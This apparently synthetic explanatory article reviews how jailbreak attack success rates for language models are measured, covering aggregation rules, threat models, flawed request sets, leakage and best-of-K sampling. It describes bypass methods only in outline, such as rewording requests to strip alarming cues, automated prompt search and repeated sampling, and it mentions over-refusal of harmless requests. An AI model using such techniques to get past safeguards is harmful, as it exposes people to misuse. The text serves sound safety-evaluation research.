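# Average jailbreak success rates across AI models: how they are measured and what they can show

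## Jailbreaks and how their success is counted

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, comply with a request that its safeguards are meant to block. The request might be for a phishing email, a piece of malware or help with a chemical weapon. Developers, academics and government laboratories test models with many jailbreaks and usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of requests, or in some studies of attempts, on which the attack worked. A headline figure may average yes-or-no results from hundreds of requests, several kinds of attack and multiple models, so it depends on how the testers summarised those results as well as on how the models behaved.

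### Safeguards and the attacks on them

Developers train language models on vast amounts of internet text, much of it objectionable, and without further work the models will reproduce such material on request. Safeguards are the measures developers add to stop models from giving harmful help. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a standardised test of attacks and defences, sorts safeguards into two levels. Refusal training changes the model itself, teaching it to recognise and decline harmful requests, often by using human judgements of good and bad answers. An external filter is a separate classifier that screens the user's input or the model's output and blocks whatever it flags, without changing the model.

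Filters were the most common defence in commercial products when Mazeika and colleagues wrote, but a jailbroken model can help a user disguise its output, which is one reason to combine filters with refusal training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers as adopting this layered approach, called defence-in-depth. As a result, tests of the bare model and of the finished product with its filters can give very different success rates under the same model name.

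Attacks vary too. A static attack has its wording fixed in advance, such as a template into which the tester inserts different requests. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's answers. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, another public test, argue that attacks must be tailored to a defence to test it properly, because attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on how often the defence can fail. An attack may be a single message or span several turns of conversation, and either a person or a program may write it. Human testers are inventive but slow. Automated methods, which use search algorithms or a second language model that drafts and revises prompts, can try far more attacks.

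These distinctions are independent of one another, since a person can paste in a static template or hold a long conversation, adapting to the model's replies. Testers also differ in their access, which ranges from only a chat window to the model's internal workings. A threat model specifies who attacks, for what purpose, with what access and budget, and what counts as success.

### One percentage from four dimensions

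Chao and colleagues give a compact formal definition of the attacker's task. Given a target model LLM, a harmful goal G and a judge, find any prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

The judge determines whether a response counts as a success. It can be a human reader, a rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another model. Judges make mistakes, and some give a graded score that the tester has to convert to a yes or no.

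A study applies that definition to thousands of cases, each involving a particular model, attack, request and attempt. An attempt is one response from the target model under an attack. Studies need to track attempts separately because language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt and then answer the same prompt a moment later.

A small invented study illustrates the next step. It has two models (A and B), two attacks (P and Q), three requests and two attempts at each combination, which makes 24 cells. Each entry below gives the judge's verdict on the first attempt, then the second.

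| Model | Attack | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | yes, no | no, yes | no, no |
| A | Q | no, no | no, no | yes, no |
| B | P | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, no |
| B | Q | no, no | no, no | no, no |

To get from here to a percentage, the tester needs a rule for each dimension. Five reasonable sets of rules give these results:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Mean of A and B |
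|---|---|---|---|
| All successes divided by all attempts (pooled rate) | 25% | 33% | 29% |
| First attempt only, averaged over attacks (one-shot rate) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Either attempt succeeds, averaged over attacks (best-of-2 rate) | 50% | 33% | 42% |
| Either attempt succeeds, most successful attack only (worst-case rate) | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Either attempt succeeds, under either attack (union coverage) | 100% | 67% | 83% |

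The same verdicts produce combined figures from 29% to 83%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Model B looks weaker under the pooled rate, model A looks weaker under the best-of-2 rate and union coverage, and the two tie under the other two rules. The rankings differ because B fails reliably, but only under one attack and on the same two requests, while A fails rarely, with its failures spread across attacks and requests.

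The rules for requests and for models are easier to overlook, because the usual choice is a plain average. All five rows count the three requests equally. If request 3 concerned a weapon and the other two concerned fake product reviews, many readers would care most that only model A ever complied with request 3. The last column counts the two models equally, which is of little use to someone who has bought model B. In real studies, testers seldom run every attack the same number of times. A pooled rate then gives the most weight to the attack with the most attempts, unlike an equal-weight mean, which is the plain average of the separate rates.

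Published definitions differ on exactly these points. Mazeika and colleagues divide successful test cases by all test cases, a test case being one prompt aimed at one harmful behaviour. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the rate for *n* requests with up to *K* attempts at each as

ASR = (number of requests with at least one success within *K* attempts) / *n*,

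and point out that this is a fraction of requests, not of responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, go further and call the very term "attack success rate" misleading, since what it normally reports is the share of the attacker's goals that were met, however many attacks that took.

The labels don't help much either. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used for two different quantities. In one large comparison of jailbreaks, it meant that at least one of an attack's variants worked on a given request. In another paper, it meant the success rate of the single best variant across all requests. If attacks P and Q were two such variants, model A's rate would be 100% under the first definition and 67% under the second.

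Studies that report an attack success rate (ASR) can also differ in two other ways. Testers may measure an attack on the requests they used to develop it or on new ones. They may also use the same prompt for every request or write a new one each time. If one prompt works on most requests in a domain, it is called a universal jailbreak, though each study sets its own threshold for "most".

### From finding failures to reporting rates

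Testers call this kind of work red teaming, a term with military origins. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union and the blue team played the United States (*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). After the attacks of September 2001, the Department of Defense set up formal red teams to catch oversights before they led to catastrophes. Such an exercise can succeed by finding one serious weakness, without measuring the percentage of attacks that work.

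Early work on language models had much the same aim, but it already reported some numbers. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot and used a classifier to detect offensive replies, which flagged 18,444 of them (3.7%). Most of the questions were innocuous, so they were hardly jailbreaks in the present sense. The team then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, and the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the new questions contained the word "invisible". The model kept repeating one successful line of questioning, so the tenfold higher rate came with a much narrower picture of how the chatbot could fail.

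For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to steer a model into harmful replies through conversation, and collected 38,961 attacks. After each conversation the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the researchers averaged those ratings to compare models of different sizes and with different safeguards. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the data mostly reflect the habits of a small group. The models that were hardest to attack also tended to stay harmless by being evasive. This was an early sign of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which success rates alone cannot detect because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero.

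Attack success rate (ASR) became the standard measure with AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions (520 in the version that later studies use). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the set to test an automated attack. It used ASR as its primary metric and counted a success whenever the model made a reasonable attempt at the task. Against OpenAI's GPT-3.5, one attack prompt succeeded on 47.4% of requests, but the rate rose to 86.6% when the researchers counted a success if any of a handful of prompts worked. For Anthropic's Claude 2, the same change raised the rate only from 1.8% to 2.1%. The paper lists these rates in the same table as those for Google's PaLM-2, although it sampled the models differently. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran on settings meant to give the same answer every time, while for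 PaLM-2 the researchers checked eight responses and accepted a success in any of them.

Other groups soon built their own tests, and by early 2024 Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in the literature on automated attacks. They also found that changing the permitted length of the model's answer could shift the success rate by up to 30%. To address these problems, they built HarmBench, which fixes the answer length and contains 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving images. They used it to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. HarmBench also has models answer deterministically, so it takes only one answer per prompt.

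Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that many papers claimed success rates near 100% for jailbreaks that often produced answers useless to an attacker. When they tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4, they got mostly empty or incoherent text. Their test set has 313 requests, chosen to be specific and answerable. Its judge gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is.

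JailbreakBench followed in April 2024 with 100 harmful behaviours, a public leaderboard and an archive of the prompts that had worked. It pairs each harmful behaviour with a harmless one on the same topic to check for over-refusal. The test sets overlap, however. AdvBench supplied 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours and about a tenth of StrongREJECT's requests, and another 27% of JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours came from HarmBench and a related competition. Agreement between the test sets is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

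Ready-made requests and judges made success rates easy to produce. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from the main conferences on language processing, machine learning and human-computer interaction. Sixty-six of them reported an attack success rate (ASR), and AdvBench was still the most reused data set.

### Who relies on the figures

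Researchers use success rates to argue that a new attack or defence beats the old ones. Developers use them to compare versions of a model and to look for weaknesses before release. Google's Gemini 1.5 team, for example, was using JailbreakBench's requests within two months of the benchmark's first appearance. Governments now test safeguards too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes extensive evaluations and treats misuse safeguards as a crucial part of deploying advanced systems safely. The institute does not always report a percentage. According to Computer Weekly's coverage of one of its reports, testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

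Buyers are in the weakest position because, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* observes, companies' security chiefs have to judge their exposure without dependable benchmarks. An average over many models tells them little about the one product they are considering, especially since robustness varies a great deal with the type of harm, the provider and the kind of access, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

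Each of these readers has to work out what a given average measures and what anyone may conclude from it. The builders of the shared test sets hoped that standard requests, judges and settings would largely answer both questions. However, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. If that is right, most of the uses just described are poorly justified. Whether it is right depends on what the testers meant to measure, which few studies spell out.

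## Deciding what the rate should measure and choosing the requests

Before running any attacks, testers have to decide what the resulting percentage should estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues draw on statistics and the social sciences for this decision, because researchers in those fields have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or the health of an economy. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates how patients in general would fare.

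### A success rate as an estimate

Anyone who cites two jailbreak success rates to show that one model is safer than another is making both an inference and an evaluation. Suppose that in a medical trial, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard treatment. Those figures fully describe three-year survival among the people in the trial. Saying that the treatment would help other patients is an inference, which requires that the participants resemble those patients and that there are enough of them. Calling the treatment better is an evaluation, because it also assumes that three-year survival is the right measure and sets aside side effects and cost.

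Chouldechova and colleagues define the underlying probability with three components. A success criterion *s* states exactly what kind of response counts as harmful help. A distribution *D* states which requests attackers make and how often. The conditions *C* cover the attacker's access, resources and methods. For an attacker who gets one attempt per request, the quantity to estimate is

α = Pr[ *s*(*R*, *G*) = 1 ],

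where *G* is a request drawn at random from *D*, and *R* is the target's response to the attack under conditions *C*. No test observes α directly. The tester replaces *D* with a finite list of requests and *s* with a judge, and uses the share of successes as the estimate.

Two rates support a comparison if they meet two requirements. One is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, the result would not show which treatment was better, however many patients they studied, because more people survive two years than three whatever the treatment. Chouldechova and colleagues found an equivalent mistake in a well-known jailbreak paper, which compared a method that had hundreds of attempts per request with a method that had one.

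Measurement validity means that each rate estimates the probability it is meant to estimate. A jailbreak test lacks it if many of the requests are harmless, just as a clinical trial would if many of the participants did not have the disease. A test also lacks it if the judge misclassifies one model's answers more often than another's.

Using the same procedure everywhere does not guarantee a valid test, and sometimes it makes the test less valid. A test for toxic speech in Canada, for example, needs different material in English and in French to measure the same thing in both. An exact definition also doesn't help if it is the wrong one. A tester could count every response containing the word "hibiscus" without error, but the count would not measure safety.

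### Whose attack, and which harms

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve and against whom. For instance, a developer whose usage policy forbids cyberattacks would require its safeguards to prevent users from carrying them out. The institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop people with access to the model from getting harmful help, from access safeguards, which keep dangerous people from gaining access. Jailbreak testers normally start with a working account, so their success rates measure only the system safeguards. If a developer relies on identity checks to exclude criminals, these rates may overstate the risk from criminals, unless they can easily open another account.

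The kind of attacker a test assumes can change its conclusion. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a Chinese model with publicly available jailbreaks. The model refused most malicious cyber requests, so someone who only copied jailbreaks from the internet would usually have failed. But GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and people who run their own copy can remove its refusal behaviour. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused.

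Much security work has both legitimate and criminal uses, so CAISI gave each of its 30 cyber requests a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. This makes a compliant answer hard to defend as legitimate help, but it also makes the request easier to recognise as harmful. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten longer tasks that required it to develop a working software exploit and had no overtly malicious framing in their instructions. A rate based on the 30 requests alone would not have shown this.

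Testers also have to decide what counts as harmful. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that no definition is valid everywhere. For example, AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. If a developer has decided to allow such answers, counting them as jailbreaks measures a difference in policy. Beyer and colleagues propose limiting shared test sets to content that most or all developers prohibit. This makes comparisons fairer but leaves out the harms that developers disagree about.

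Even when everyone agrees on the categories, the requests can differ in difficulty from one category to another. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. If a model complies more often with "adult content" requests than with "hate" requests, the adult content requests may simply have been milder.

### Requests that are too mild or too blatant

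Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear case of this in a large comparison of jailbreaks. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran 17 attack methods against eight models, using 160 requests in 16 categories taken from the usage policies of five large technology companies. They wanted to improve on earlier sets and had noticed, for example, that AdvBench contained 24 requests about bombs. They picked requests from existing sets, removed duplicates, and had a language model write more. Two people then checked that each request belonged in its category.

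The method for generating requests came from *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreaks circulating online. The study asked a model to list questions it could not answer under OpenAI's usage policy. It also put every request to the models without a jailbreak as a control, as did Chu and colleagues.

The rate at which these unmodified requests "succeeded" ranged from 31% for Meta's Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna, a model without specific safeguards. The models may have been very unsafe, or many of the requests may have been harmless. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* had a cleaner control. DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every unmodified request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, while jailbreaks succeeded 98–100% of the time, so the jailbreaks clearly made the difference.

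Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests and found that many did not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. One request in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. They then checked all ten requests in the political category against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for only one request. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

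The recurring problem was that the requests asked whether the model could do something but didn't include enough detail for it to do so. One asked whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. Llama 3 replied that it could and requested more information. It treated the question as one about marketing, since the request never mentioned politics. The one clear violation was a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which Llama 3 refused to answer.

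There is some room for disagreement here. OpenAI's policy forbade "facilitating" political campaigning as well as doing it, so a strict reader might count several of the borderline cases as violations. The detailed check also covered only one category and one company's policy. However, the original study's own figures suggest that the problem went further:

| Category | Success rate without a jailbreak | Average success rate with jailbreaks |
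|---|---|---|
| AI usage disclosure | 94% | 64% |
| Impersonation | 88% | 61% |
| Political activities | 86% | 67% |
| Adult content | 83% | 61% |
| Well-being infringement | 79% | 64% |
| Unauthorised practice | 78% | 64% |
| Malicious software | 15% | 44% |
| Terrorist content | 8% | 34% |
| Hate, unfairness or harassment | 6% | 38% |

The first six categories account for roughly three-quarters of all the successes without a jailbreak, and in each of them the jailbreaks lowered the rate. This would be expected if the models would answer the plain question and the jailbreak garbled it or made it look suspicious. In the last three categories, the jailbreaks raised the rate, as intended. Llama 3's overall average success rate was 39% without a jailbreak and 29% with one.

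Harmless requests can reverse a ranking as well as inflate a rate. In a hypothetical set of 160 requests, 60 are harmless. Model X answers all 60 and refuses the other 100, so its success rate is 38%. Model Y refuses half of the harmless requests but helps with 20 of the harmful ones, so its rate is 31%. Y looks safer only because it refused 30 harmless requests, even though it gave harmful help 20 times and X never did.

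This is why Chouldechova and colleagues reject one of the study's main conclusions. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban, and took this as a sign that it is hard to make models follow policy. If most of the answers did not clearly break the policy, the success rate is not evidence of this difficulty.

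AdvBench has nearly the opposite fault. Golchin and Wetter (*Intent Laundering*, 2026) argue that its requests are unrealistically blatant, full of phrases such as "without getting caught" that real attackers would rarely use. When they reworded the requests to remove such cues but keep the harmful aim, the average success rate across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5%. This jump suggests that the original set largely tests whether models react to alarming words. But Golchin and Wetter also use the rewording as a jailbreak itself, so the higher figure is not simply what AdvBench would have shown with more realistic wording.

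AdvBench is also repetitive. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of its 520 requests were nearly identical to at least one other, and over 11% were almost exact copies. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from a set of school math problems. A model that refuses one of these requests will probably refuse its near-copies too, so the 520 results contain much less information than results from 520 distinct requests would.

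Most request sets are small. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%, even if the requests are a random sample of the ones that matter. Some studies use as few as 40 or 50 requests. A set that small keeps research affordable and can be enough to show that an attack works nearly every time, but it cannot distinguish between two models whose rates differ by a few points.

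### Public and private requests

Public request sets let different laboratories compare results, but developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. A model can then learn to refuse the requests in the test, or others with similar wording, without becoming much better at refusing harmful requests in general. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of developers who include a test set in the training data for their next model without the evaluators' knowledge. Scores for the old and new models then no longer measure the same thing, even though the test is unchanged.

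*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, includes a controlled demonstration of leakage. 30% of its cases are public and the rest are private. The paper tests two systems built for the study to exploit the public cases. One had those cases and the experts' recommendations in its prompt, and the other was a small model trained on those cases. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

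Evidence of leakage in actual safeguards is harder to interpret. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten external filters on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, while the accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by just 6.5 points. Young suspects that the filters' training data included public prompts. But the new prompts also differed in style, since many presented harmful requests as business or research tasks. All but ten of the new prompts were harmful, whereas the public prompts included harmless ones, which a permissive filter classifies correctly because it blocks little.

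Keeping requests private prevents most leakage but also stops outsiders from checking them. Chouldechova and colleagues could find faults in the 160 requests only because Chu and colleagues had published them. CAISI's 30 cyber requests are private, so readers have to rely on its description. Releasing a sample and holding back the rest, as the medical benchmark's creators did, is a reasonable compromise. Beyer and colleagues suggest that makers of public sets release new requests regularly, perhaps every quarter.

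### Which version of the target

RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes an AI model, the trained network itself, from an AI system, which is the model plus its interface, filters and other surroundings. A success rate for "the model" could refer to the bare weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), a version that other companies' software can use, or a consumer product with every filter switched on.

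In its test of GLM-5.2, CAISI accessed the American models through their developers' commercial services, with the same filters that the public gets. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and the models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and ran them on its own servers. CAISI warns that tests of the two Chinese developers' own online services might give different results, particularly for safeguards.

Whether this comparison makes sense depends on what it is meant to show. If the goal is to measure how easily someone can get harmful help from each release, it makes sense to test the American models with filters and the Chinese ones without, because attackers can download only the Chinese ones. But the filters confound a comparison of how well each company trains its models to refuse. NIST, CAISI's parent body, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests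 under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Interpreting that gap also requires knowing which safeguards were active on each side.

Smaller technical choices also affect the success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and varied only the set-up. With the developer's system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as how they formatted the conversation and whether they compressed the model's weights. Without the system prompt, it dropped to 47%. With only 100 requests, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the drop to 47% is too large for that. Testers therefore cannot assume that removing the system prompt makes a model easier to break, or that testing without it shows the worst case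 for the finished product.

### Not knowing what real attackers do

An obvious objection to the framework is that nobody knows the real distribution *D*. Outside testers cannot see companies' logs, the logs are not a complete record of misuse, and attackers change their methods as safeguards change. Researchers who study attacks on image recognition can at least agree on an exact limit to how far an attacker may alter a picture. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who study language models have not agreed even on how to define the difficulty of an attack.

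This is a good reason to distrust claims about how safe a model is in general, but narrower claims can still hold. A tester can define *D* as a specific list of malware requests, all with equal weight, and compare two models on that list without knowing anything about real attackers. The conclusion then applies only to that list. A company that has logs of real use can conclude more. Chouldechova and colleagues note that if the requests came from real use of a deployed system, a higher rate in one category would show that the system gives that kind of harmful help more readily in practice, though not that it is inherently more vulnerable there.

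If one model has a lower success rate than another for every type of request, its average is lower whatever weight each type gets. In Chu and colleagues' results, jailbreaks worked less often on Llama 3 than on Vicuna for hate (12% against 63%), malicious software (21% against 69%) and political activities (43% against 78%). Llama 3 would therefore have the lower average across those three categories under any weighting.

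GPT-4, which faced fewer of the attacks, had a lower jailbreak success rate than Vicuna for terrorist content (24% against 68%) but a higher one for political activities (89% against 78%). Which model looks safer could depend on how much weight the political requests get, and most of those requests were not clear violations.

### A worked threat model

Suppose a company wants to know whether the second version of its AI assistant is better than the first at refusing to help unskilled criminals. The test below is invented, but several of its features come from CAISI's test.

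| Choice | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone with no security training and an ordinary paid account, who copies jailbreaks from public websites without adapting them |
| Harms | Malware, phishing, account theft and sabotage |
| Success criterion | The answer contains instructions or code that would advance the crime; vague or purely defensive advice does not count |
| Requests | 200 unpublished requests, 50 for each harm, each with a stated criminal purpose; two reviewers confirm that a full answer would break the company's policy |
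| Control | The same 200 requests without a jailbreak |
| Target | The public service, with its normal system prompt and filters; the company records the exact version and date |
| Conditions | The most successful of 30 public jailbreaks for each version, in a single message, with one attempt per request |

The company should use a separate set of requests to choose the most successful jailbreak. If it used the same 200 for choosing and for scoring, it would tend to pick a jailbreak that happened to work well on those requests, and the rate would be too high. CAISI uses separate requests when it tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents. The jailbreak may differ between the two versions, which is fine here because a real attacker would also use whatever worked best.

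The quantity to estimate, α, is now the probability that a request of this kind, sent once with the best of these jailbreaks, gets useful criminal help from the public service. Suppose the jailbreak succeeds on 60 of the 200 requests against version 1 and on 36 against version 2, giving rates of 30% and 18%. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 4 to 20 percentage points. With 50 requests and the same percentages, it would run from about −5 to 29 points, so the company could not rule out that version 2 was slightly worse.

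With 200 requests, the company can say that version 2 is harder for this sort of attacker to misuse for these four kinds of crime. The claim does not cover skilled attackers who write their own jailbreaks, or requests that hide their criminal purpose. If the company also sells the model to other businesses without the filters, the 18% does not apply to their products, which need a separate test.

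## Setting the number of attempts

The company in the last example gave its attacker one attempt per request. Many attackers would try more than once, since asking again takes little effort, and researchers often allow hundreds or thousands of attempts. A one-shot rate and a best-of-K rate for the same attack on the same model can therefore differ greatly. The gap depends on how the chance of success varies across requests, which readers cannot determine from either rate alone.

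### How small chances add up

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If *p* is 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, 60% for 90 and 98% for 392. The model is as likely to refuse the last attempt as the first, so the rise comes only from the number of attempts.

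The formula does not describe adaptive attacks, where *p* changes from one attempt to the next. It also fails if the attempts do not differ. Sending a fixed prompt 100 times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends that testers check for this by reporting the share of distinct responses to each request. In its main tests, the typical share was 97% or more.

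Most of the variation between responses comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, a model is supposed to give the same answer every time. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested this by sending 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's only 58.5%. Even a one-shot rate measured at temperature zero can therefore depend partly on luck.

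### 392 attempts against one

The mismatched comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised comes from Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023). Their method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings the model uses to choose its words. They tried 49 settings with eight responses each, or 392 responses per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. They compared this with Zou and colleagues' automated attack, which refined its prompt over 500 steps but got only one response to the final version. On Meta's Llama 2 13B, the success rate was 89% for varying the settings and 31% for the automated attack.

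Those figures cannot show which method is better. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly count as a successful jailbreak under the first procedure but almost certainly not under the second. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count the automated attack as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate prompts worked. Either method might have the higher success rate under that comparison.

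They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings, using two sizes of Llama 2. The one-shot success rate stayed at roughly 20% under almost all the settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot average, but over 49 attempts, the requests that now had a small chance of success added many new successes.

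### Repeating the plain request

Because repeated attempts can raise the success rate so much, a jailbreak that gets many attempts should outperform the same number of attempts without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this baseline on Llama 2 7B, using the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison. They sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request at a very high temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%.

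Many of the 160 requests were mild, so the 83% does not mean that the model gave seriously harmful help on five requests out of six. Chouldechova and colleagues also used a different judge, so the gap between 83% and 88% is only approximate. But the mild requests affect the jailbreaks' scores too, so there is little evidence that most of the jailbreaks did better than asking repeatedly.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the exercise under more ordinary conditions. They gave Llama 2 7B 50 much more blatant requests from AdvBench and sampled 100 responses to each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. With one response per request, the model complied with none of them. With 100, it complied at least once with 50% of the requests according to their strictest automated judge, and with about 42% according to one author's informal reading. Two looser judges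 gave 80% and 100%, partly because a judge had 100 chances to make a mistake on each request.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and neither experiment shows how newer models respond to repeated requests. The baseline is worth running however they respond. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing unmodified requests with both a single attempt and the attack's full number of attempts, which separates the effect of the jailbreak from the effect of repetition.

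### The same average with different risks

A one-shot rate is the average of *p* over all requests. Very different sets of requests can share the same average, as in these four invented cases:

| Chance of success per attempt | One-shot | Best-of-10 | Best-of-100 | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every request | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| Varies widely, close to zero for many requests | 2% | 16% | 56% | 85% |
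| 20% on a tenth of requests, zero on the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% on one request in 50, zero on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the top row, an attacker who keeps trying can eventually get an answer to any request. In the bottom row, repeating a request doesn't help, because the model always answers a few requests and never answers the others. A developer could find and repair those few failures, but the top case requires a general improvement or a limit on repeated attempts.

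For a given one-shot rate, the best-of-K rate is highest when every request has the same *p*, so putting the average into the formula gives an upper limit rather than an estimate. In the company's test, version 2 of its assistant had a one-shot rate of 18%, and version 1 had a rate of 30%. With 20 attempts, the rate could be anywhere from 18% to 98% for version 2 and from 30% to over 99% for version 1. Version 2 might therefore be easier to break in 20 attempts, despite its lower one-shot rate.

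Such reversals occur in practice. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One used a model trained to write attack text, and the other made random changes to the letters of the request. The trained model did better on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

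### From exponential decay to a power law

For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 13% after 100 attempts and about two in a billion after 1,000. The average success rate over many requests usually improves much more slowly. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported that the negative logarithm of this rate falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, across several models and types of input. When the success rate is high, this logarithm nearly equals the failure rate, so the failure rate also falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts.

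*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where the power law comes from. Brown and colleagues had found the same pattern in repeated attempts at maths problems, so it was not peculiar to jailbreaks. Using results for 159 HarmBench requests, Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the decay was exponential for each request. The power law appeared only when they averaged over requests, because attempts on a few requests with a tiny *p* keep failing long after the others have succeeded.

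A Beta distribution makes the calculation simple. This is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The density at *p* is *p*^(*a*−1) (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1) / B(*a*, *b*), where B(*a*, *b*) is the constant that makes the total equal 1. A small *a* means that many requests have a *p* close to zero. To get the average failure rate after *K* attempts, multiply the density by (1 − *p*)^*K* and integrate:

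average failure rate = ∫ (1 − *p*)^*K* · *p*^(*a*−1) (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1) / B(*a*, *b*) d*p* = B(*a*, *b* + *K*) / B(*a*, *b*).

The integral, taken from 0 to 1, is easy because the extra factor only changes the exponent of (1 − *p*) from *b* − 1 to *b* + *K* − 1. Writing B in terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, gives

Γ(*a* + *b*) Γ(*b* + *K*) / [Γ(*b*) Γ(*a* + *b* + *K*)] ≈ *c* · *K*^(−*a*) for large *K*,

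where *c* = Γ(*a* + *b*) / Γ(*b*). The exponential has become a power law whose exponent is *a*.

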